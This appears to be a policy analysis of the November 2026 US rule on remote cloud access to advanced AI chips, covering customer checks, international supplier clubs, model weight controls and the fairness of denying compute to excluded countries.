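American export law applies to goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. A company in Shanghai that rents chips in Malaysia receives none of these, because the chips stay in Malaysia and only the company's data and results cross the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security had therefore advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice, which cloud companies had widely relied on.

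Chinese companies could get round the controls by renting chips instead of buying them. Since late 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any firm with a Chinese parent, wherever it is, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026). But a Malaysian-owned company could buy the same chips and rent them to a Chinese firm.

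*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips as the controls on China tightened. According to NDTV Profit, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses grew from 8% to 22% before the company stopped publishing the figure. A billing address does not show where the chips went, so on its own this growth is weak evidence of diversion or renting, though it is consistent with both.

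### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau's rule on remote access became public on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It applies to data centres outside the United States that serve companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or another country under an American arms embargo.

| Who | Duty under the rule |
|---|---|
| Seller of advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre | Obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them; get a licence if covered companies will have access above the threshold |
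| Foreign data centre | Get a licence before giving covered companies access above the threshold, even if it bought the chips for another purpose |
| Data centre already serving covered companies | Get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Get a licence, whatever the chips are for |
| Seller to an American-owned recipient in those five countries | No licence, but monthly reports on the products, quantities and end users |

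The Bureau chose the five countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every party has prior approval.

A seller cannot protect itself by not asking who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information about them, or cannot, the Bureau will presume that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers must also look beyond the data centre's direct customers. If a Singaporean AI company rents the chips and trains a model for a firm in Beijing, the Bureau counts that as access for the Beijing firm.

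The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, summed over all the chips that covered companies can use. The National Law Review converts this to 758 H100s. Under the assumptions used earlier for the Diffusion Rule's caps, that many H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and would need about 12 years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold is therefore far below what frontier training takes, and it will affect many Chinese companies that only want to run models or train small ones.

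The Bureau measures the size of a cluster, not the work done on it. A customer that rented 10,000 H100s for a week would also perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its provider would need a licence. The threshold applies to each data centre, or to each group of "linked" data centres that work as a single pool, so it does not limit how much one customer can rent in total. Spreading a training run over several sites would probably link them, but a customer could still run separate jobs in unconnected data centres.

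The new requirement does not cover computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, provided the seller reports it. It also does not cover computing inside the United States. The National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have never been exported, so the rule's text does not apply to a Chinese company that rents them.

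### Doubts about the legal basis

WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau has the authority for all of this. The Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not, and the Bureau went ahead with the rule anyway. It announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

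The Bureau has also reinterpreted its 2023 rule on chips exported "for an entity" based in China. It now holds that the phrase has always covered a data centre where a Chinese company rents more than half the computing power, and it advises firms that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past deals contestable. Nvidia will not supply buyers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit.

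Congress may instead settle the question of authority. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package, also contains provisions meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. Without the final text, it is unclear how far those provisions would support the Bureau's rule.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Before the rule existed, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed customer checks for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They adapted the idea from banks, which must verify who their clients are. Under their proposal, cloud providers would identify customers who use more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report those that match a high-risk profile to the Commerce Department. The government could then order a provider to refuse particular customers.

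Egan and Heim argued against banning Chinese customers altogether. A ban, in their view, would cost American cloud companies business and push China to develop its own chips or find other providers. They also thought renting out chips gave suppliers more control than selling them, because a cloud provider can measure how much each customer uses and cut it off at any time. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they could apply a limit without looking at the customer's data.

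The November rule adopts the customer checks but sets the threshold much lower than Egan and Heim seem to have intended. They wanted one that would apply only to high-risk frontier training. Officials will consider licences case by case, so how close the policy comes to a ban depends on how many they approve. If they refuse nearly all, Chinese demand will move to domestic chips, and American officials will no longer see what those customers are training.

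### One member's cloud and another's refusal

If Japan refused to let a Japanese provider rent 20,000 chips to a company with links to a foreign army, the company could immediately apply to a provider in another member state. Any member that allowed the rental would undo Japan's refusal. Because nothing would be exported, the existing clubs' rules would not require that member to report the rental.

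Members would have to agree that renting out computing above a certain size counts as an export, even from data centres on their own soil. The United States has not applied its new rule to data centres at home, so an American provider could serve a customer that another member had refused. Members would also need the same test for who counts as a foreign customer. The American test is based on the customer's ultimate parent company, and a member that checked only the customer's address would let the same company in through a subsidiary.

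Governments would also need to pool their reports on large cloud customers to catch companies that split their rentals between countries. Under the American threshold, a company could rent 750 H100s in each of four countries, 3,000 in all, without any of its providers needing a licence. Cloud companies would resist sharing customer lists with foreign officials, and competition law may stop them from sharing the lists with one another. Egan and Heim wanted the American government to publish guidance on the competition law problem.

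Notices of refusal would work better for cloud services than for goods. A Wassenaar notice can arrive after another member has shipped the machine, but a cloud contract can end at any time. Even after a late notice, the member that refused the customer could object, and the member serving that customer could cut off its access.

The hardest question is who would have to belong. Five states can withhold the newest chips and the machines for making them, but the data centres are in many more countries, including Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and the Gulf states. The United States has dealt with this by applying its rule to anyone who holds an advanced American chip, wherever the data centre is. It has also given host governments reasons to help. When officials consider licences for the five countries, they will weigh how well each one controls exports and cooperates with the Bureau, according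 to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on what they sell to the United States.

A host government can help in ways that a foreign licensing office can't, such as sending inspectors. The day after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, Malaysia's trade ministry said that every data centre operator in the country would be advised not to host or serve the listed firms (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Malaysia did this without a seat in a supplier club or a vote on the list. Its cooperation may last longer if it gets a say in these decisions, because its data centres lose the customers.

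Without cooperation between countries, customers can switch to data centres in another country. American officials have accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and NDTV Profit cites reports that the company also sought access in Europe.

### Model weights

Training a model may occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, but the finished model can fit on a portable drive. If it has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries one billion bits per second would transmit it in about two and a quarter hours.

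This is why the AI Diffusion Rule would have made operators restrict any connection fast enough to copy the weights within six months. A connection of half a megabit per second, slower than most home internet lines, could copy a one-terabyte file in that time.

The same rule put weights on the American control list for the first time. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also have covered some weights produced abroad with American chips. The Bureau announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted the control on weights, as Holland & Knight explain. The government can still restrict a particular model, as its letter to Anthropic about Mythos and Fable showed. But it has no general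 licence requirement for weights, although it has just tightened its control of the chips used to produce them.

A control on closed weights would be workable because a few companies hold the most capable ones and know who receives them. A club's main task would be to agree on security standards against theft, which licensing does not prevent.

American export rules do not apply to technology or software that its owner has made freely available to the public, and the Diffusion Rule kept that principle for openly published model weights. Licensing these weights would also be difficult in practice, because a licensing officer assesses a buyer and an intended use, but a developer who posts a model on a public website does not know who will download it. Once someone has downloaded the model, neither the developer nor the government can take it back.

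A club could in theory make its members require a licence before publication. Each government would then have to regulate what its own citizens publish, which would raise constitutional objections, at least in the United States. The club would also have to include every country with a capable developer. Gomes argues that no single jurisdiction can contain published weights, and a club without China would have much the same problem, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy. By the end of that year Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than two million of them.

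Gomes goes further and argues that restricting open models could make the world less safe by pushing users towards smuggled hardware and unaudited providers. Some of the evidence is thin. For example, Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools, but the behaviour of office workers is a poor guide to that of people who want to cause serious harm. The argument is stronger for countries that cannot train their own models, because their governments and companies would lose their main alternative to renting from foreign firms.

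The value of guarding closed weights depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about a year in 2024 and, on its index of general capabilities, at about three months in October 2025. Such scores may overstate open models' abilities, because developers can train for well-known tests. Elcano estimates that the United States leads China by six to 18 months, which is probably a better guide to the most demanding tasks. On these figures, a club that prevented every theft would keep a new capability out of general circulation for between a few months and a year and a half.

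### What chips still limit

A club could do the most about remote access, because large clusters belong to identifiable companies that can cut off a customer. Diversion is harder to address because stopping it depends on customs officers and courts in the countries the chips pass through, but location checks and shared information would make it riskier and more expensive. A club of chip suppliers can do almost nothing about model weights published by a developer outside the club, except affect how widely people use them.

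For example, holding the trillion-parameter model's one-terabyte file takes at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Suppose the model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each fragment of a word it writes, since models this size usually activate only some of their parameters at a time. Each fragment then takes about 10¹¹ operations, roughly two for every active parameter. If each copy writes 50 fragments a second and the chips achieve 10% of their full speed, one chip's worth of computing can serve 20 copies.

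| Copies running at once | H100s needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 260 | 13 | Two ordinary eight-chip servers |
| About 15,000 | 758 | The threshold in the November 2026 rule |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | A capped country's three-year allowance under the Diffusion Rule |

The assumptions are rough, and a different model or a better-run data centre could change the results by a factor of several. Still, a small group with stolen or downloaded weights needs only a couple of servers to get advice from the model, and no chip control will reliably stop the group from getting them. Toner's example is someone running eight processors in a basement. A government that wants a million copies to write software, search for weaknesses in foreign networks or do research needs a large data centre, which a club can more easily find and refuse to supply.

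This limit also weakens over time. Gomes cites a finding that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Part of that fall came from smaller models that do the same work with fewer operations, so a fixed stock of chips can now run many more copies of a model that capable. A country the club refuses to supply can therefore do more each year with the chips it has, but it can run far fewer copies of the newest models than countries that can keep buying chips.

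## Is it fair to deny compute to excluded states?

Hospitals, schools and farm advisers want to run many copies of good AI models, as armies do. When a supplier club refuses chips to a country, it also withholds them from civilians who could use them, under rules the country had no part in writing. Even if the country's government has attacked nobody, broken no treaty and trained no dangerous model, officials from five rich economies could decide how fast its universities and clinics adopt a general-purpose technology, and that government could not vote against the decision or appeal it. Those five economies would keep the best chips for their own companies, which do most of the training the club considers risky.

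### Who has the chips

The club would add to an existing inequality. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, listed the "cloud regions" where six large American and Chinese cloud companies had data centres, and the AI chips customers could rent in each. They found AI chips in 101 of these regions, in 30 countries.

| Place | Cloud regions with AI chips | Newest Nvidia chip on offer |
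|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | A100 (2020) |
| United States | 22 | H100 (2023) |
| European Union | 11 | H100, in the Netherlands only |
| South America | 4 | V100 (2017) |
| India | 3 | A100 |
| Africa | 1 | V100 |

Researchers who took a census of cloud regions called countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North" and those with older chips, better suited to running finished models, the "Compute South". Most countries had no cloud region and belonged to the "Compute Desert". The census counted regions instead of chips and left out private clusters and Google's own processors. Experts whom the researchers interviewed thought counting chips would make the American lead look larger.

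Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The American share of new supply rose from 60–63% in 2022–24 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

These figures show where the chips are, but people elsewhere can use those chips too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large systems are available over the cloud. In mid-2025, more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025).

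Export controls also explain little of the inequality outside China. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that most other countries also had old chips, although they were free to buy new ones, and suggest that cloud companies install new chips first where they already have the most customers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, and that training a leading model may cost a billion dollars by 2027. A chip club would therefore take little from the poorest countries at present. It would matter far more to India, Brazil or Saudi Arabia, which have the money and ambition to build large data centres.

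### The promise in Article IV

Nuclear suppliers have faced a similar objection for half a century. Their critics can cite Article IV of the NPT, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. The article was part of a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and expected peaceful technology and negotiations towards disarmament in return.

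In 1975 seven suppliers began meeting privately in London to write export rules. The rules, published in 1978, called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to anyone, including NPT parties that already accepted inspection. Critics called the group the London Club and described it as a cartel. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has complained at successive NPT review conferences of "undue restrictions" on peaceful exports. It wants any controls to come from agreements that all states can negotiate and join.

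The suppliers answer that Article IV protects only activities that respect the promise not to build nuclear weapons, and that a general duty to cooperate does not oblige any firm to sell a particular machine. They also argue that controls make trade possible, because without controls few governments would let their firms sell reactors.

Both sides can cite cases from the nuclear trade. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and South Korean companies then built it four reactors. After Iran's 1979 revolution, however, a West German company abandoned a half-built reactor at Bushehr, and Eurodif, a European enrichment company in which Iran had invested, supplied no fuel. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as the reason they must enrich uranium at home. The argument is convenient for a government that later hid enrichment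 work from inspectors, but the suppliers' conduct does support it.

Attempts to settle the dispute have achieved little. An IAEA committee discussed guarantees of supply from 1980 to 1987 without reaching agreement. In 1995 the NPT's parties asked for more openness about export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group held public seminars in 1997 and 1999, where buyers learned more about the rules but gained no vote on them.

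A chip club would have no equivalent of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits parties to facilitate the exchange of nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Treaty members that are denied nuclear supplies can demand that suppliers honor that commitment. States excluded from a chip club would be worse off, because its members would have made them no such promise.

### What left-out governments have said and done

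Several governments objected when the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers. The top tier left out Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe. The Carnegie Endowment reports complaints from India and Israel, and Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, protested publicly. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's exclusion was puzzling because it belongs to NATO, the EU and all four supplier clubs.

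Washington dropped the rule that May after lobbying by American chip companies and complaints from abroad. The excluded governments got what they wanted, but no procedure gave them a right to it.

Some governments looked for other suppliers or made their own deals. A late 2024 Carnegie Endowment article reports that Saudi Arabia, then under American restrictions, expanded joint ventures with China's Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The Emirates instead bargained with Washington, removing Huawei equipment and promising to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

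Others have asked for universal rules. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, China, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Later that month China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China offered to host it in Shanghai and invited developing countries in particular to join. It was still a proposal when Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025. China has an interest in a body that would not restrict it, and it has few chips to offer members because Huawei cannot meet demand at home.

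Some of the states that call clubs unfair will join when invited. India and the Emirates signed the BRICS statement and then joined the American-led Pax Silica. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, condemned "nuclear apartheid", and in 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This may mean that such states object only to their own exclusion, but it may equally mean that a government gains little from staying outside a club it cannot abolish.

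### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

On 12 December 2022, two months after the United States tightened its chip controls, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It argued that the controls discriminated between trading partners and broke the general ban on restricting exports. The United States replied that a WTO panel could not review questions of national security. The case appears never to have gone beyond formal consultations, the first stage.

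Washington was relying on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security if the action concerns nuclear material, arms or military supplies, or comes in a time of "war or other emergency in international relations". Governments disagree about who decides whether those conditions are met. In 2019 a panel hearing Ukraine's complaint against Russian transit restrictions held that judges may check whether an emergency exists, and found that one did. Three days before China filed its complaint, other panels found no such emergency behind American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so the rulings never took effect.

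An excluded state could probably win a ruling against some chip controls but gain nothing from it. China's position is also awkward, because it defends its own export licences for rare earths on security grounds.

WTO law offers a test of fair treatment. If a club refused chips to a Brazilian company because Brazil did not regulate frontier AI, its members could hardly justify the refusal by claiming an emergency in their relations with Brazil. They would need another exception, such as the one for protecting human life and health, which governments may not use to discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation.

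The Appellate Body applied that condition in 1998, after India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing rules did not protect sea turtles. The judges accepted the ban's aim but objected to how the United States applied it. American officials had required essentially the same rules that applied at home, without considering whether other rules might protect turtles equally well. They had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas and given them three years to adapt, but gave the Asian countries four months. Applicants had no hearing, written reasons or appeal. The United States changed its procedures, and in 2001 it won a second challenge from Malaysia. The ruling allowed it to make market access conditional on another country's policy, so long as it did so fairly.

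### Consent, procedure, results and equal treatment

People who call a club illegitimate may mean that nobody consented to it, that it decides unfairly, that it does more harm than good, or that it treats similar countries differently. A club can have some of these faults without having the others.

The defence that a seller needs no buyer's consent to refuse a sale is convincing when other states are free to sell, but less so when every supplier refuses together, because the buyer then has to accept their terms or go without. Some controls also bind people in other countries. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian company in Malaysia may need an American licence to rent its own chips to a Chinese customer. Fudan University makes a similar complaint about the draft rule that Washington withdrew in March 2026. The university expected American officials to inspect foreign data centres and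 read their logs, leaving the centres on local soil but under American management. IAEA inspectors also enter foreign plants, but they work for an agency that the inspected state has usually joined, under an agreement it has signed. China claimed the same kind of authority over foreign companies as the United States in its suspended rules on goods containing Chinese rare earths.

Requiring every state's consent may be too strict a standard. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), rejected it partly because many governments do not represent their people. They gave more weight to the continuing consent of democratic states. They also asked whether an institution respects basic rights, does better than the available alternatives and follows its stated rules. A chip club could meet their standard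 without North Korea's approval, but it would have trouble doing so if India and Brazil rejected it.

The existing clubs do poorly on procedural fairness. One member can veto an applicant that meets every published criterion, and a refused buyer does not see the denial notification, so it cannot correct a mistake in it. The Diffusion Rule named the countries in its top tier but, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, did not mention any way to move up from the middle tier. The Endowment thought this omission encouraged the belief that the policy was meant to shut out developing countries permanently.

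Good results could justify denying a good deal of compute to excluded states. If a club stopped someone from using AI to design a pathogen, people in excluded countries would benefit as much as anyone. But earlier clubs mostly delayed access to restricted technology and raised its cost, and a club that only protected its members' lead would disadvantage outsiders for its members' benefit. This justification also depends on whether members accept the same limits.

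Supplier controls have their worst record on equal treatment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group excused India from a condition it applied to Pakistan. The Diffusion Rule gave every country in the middle tier the same basic cap of 49,901 H100s, which was one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every eight in Iceland. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced American chips to a Brazilian-owned data centre but not to an American-owned one in the same city. Ownership may affect the risk of diversion, but the rule applies this assumption to whole countries at a time.

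### Would limiting denial to the largest clusters be enough?

Many useful systems need little computing power. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which forecasts the weather ten days ahead, on 32 of its own chips in about four weeks. The World Bank sees a trend towards "small AI", meaning applications for farming, health care and education that run on ordinary phones, according to RCC's *World Bank Report on AI* (2025).

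Training a national language model takes more compute, but still far less than training a frontier model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines whether Brazil and Mexico could train a model about the size of DeepSeek's on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in 90 or 150 days. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each active parameter, and DeepSeek's model uses about 37 billion parameters at a time.

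6 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That would take about 820 H100s for 90 days, or 490 for 150 days, on the same assumptions as the earlier chip cap calculations. Under the Diffusion Rule, one company in a middle-tier country could have bought 1,699 H100s in a year without a licence.

Limiting denial to large clusters therefore answers most of the objection about medicine, farming and education. Belfield expects critics to say that his Secure Chips Agreement creates an unfair divide, and replies that the controlled chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips. That is only partly reassuring, because most training of advanced models uses those chips. The Brazilian model would also be trained with about one forty-fifth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that marked the frontier in the Diffusion Rule, so Brazil would still depend on foreign companies for the best systems.

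Excluded states also have reason to doubt that the threshold would stay high. The November 2026 rule sets it at 758 H100s for companies based in China and other embargoed countries, low enough to cover the 90-day version of this modest run. A promise to leave smaller clusters alone would be more credible if the club put it in writing and raised the limit as chips improved.

### Open admission

A club that admits any state meeting published criteria can address the complaints about procedure and equal treatment, provided its members do not keep a veto. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace comes closest to this, since buyers could join too. The shrimp case suggests that fairness would also require letting applicants meet the standard by their own methods, giving them the same time to prepare as others, and offering those refused written reasons and an appeal to someone other than the members that refused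 them.

Most countries could easily meet the conditions for admission. A state with no frontier developer and no large data centres could pass a law, keep a register of its few chips and wait to be admitted. It would be harder for a country such as Saudi Arabia, which would need inspectors and regulators it may not have. Richer members could train them, as the IAEA trains nuclear regulators.

Opening a club to any state that meets its criteria does not mean those states consented to the criteria, because the founders wrote them before others could join. A club whose purpose is to keep China behind also cannot admit every state that qualifies.

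### Guaranteed access

Members could also compensate outsiders with computing power instead of chips. The nuclear precedent is a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, where the IAEA has held about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium since 2019. A state that meets the inspection conditions and loses its supply for political reasons can buy from it, and the IAEA's director general decides without asking the suppliers. When the agency's board approved the bank in 2010, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa were among those that abstained. Some developing countries feared that guaranteed fuel would become a reason to deny them the right to make their own.

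Belfield's proposed AI agency would similarly both share benefits and enforce safeguards. He notes that France's AI commission suggested a €500 million international fund and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. The suppliers' contribution need not be large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Setting aside 1% would provide 171,000, which on the rough figures used earlier could run more than three million copies of a trillion-parameter model at once. *Position* (2026) instead proposes taxing the use of AI models, which countries without chips could also do.

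Subsidised access to monitored cloud services would be a good deal for many governments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that countries behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from controlling it themselves. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, expects that such access would also keep more users visible to auditors.

But a cloud customer can lose its service overnight, as Anthropic's foreign users found when Washington restricted two of its models. Gomes warns that cheap access replaces dependence on hardware with dependence on a platform, and sends national data through foreign companies. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that states without their own compute cannot enforce their rules, because whoever controls the chips can ignore those rules when it matters most. It proposes that these states pool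 enough compute to fall back on. A club could help by letting an international body own part of the reserved capacity and place it in several countries, which would copy the feature that makes the fuel bank credible.

### The harm of unchecked spread

Defenders of denial also argue that safety requires some inequality. The Carnegie Endowment sets out the reasoning of those who would confine advanced AI to a few allies. The United States and China already have reasons to cut corners in their race, and with three or four competitors, each would have even less time to test its models. A government could also seize a large data centre on its soil, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

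Safety is a good reason not to help another country build a frontier programme, but it gives little reason to refuse smaller clusters. About 82% of the computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and China. If the main danger comes from racing at the frontier, rules for other countries would leave most of that danger in place, and the same reasoning supports limits on the suppliers' own developers. Exclusion may also weaken safety work. The Carnegie Endowment notes that India and the United Arab Emirates had tentatively begun to join international efforts on AI safety, and might lose interest if Washington restricted their access to chips and models.

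None of these replies gives outsiders a say in the rules. The IAEA partly solved this problem on its 35-seat board. The outgoing board designates 13 members, mainly the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 by region. A chip club could similarly give buyers seats on the body that sets its criteria and thresholds, and leave export licences to national governments. Suppliers could then be outvoted on rules they are supposed to apply, and some might prefer to keep their own lists.
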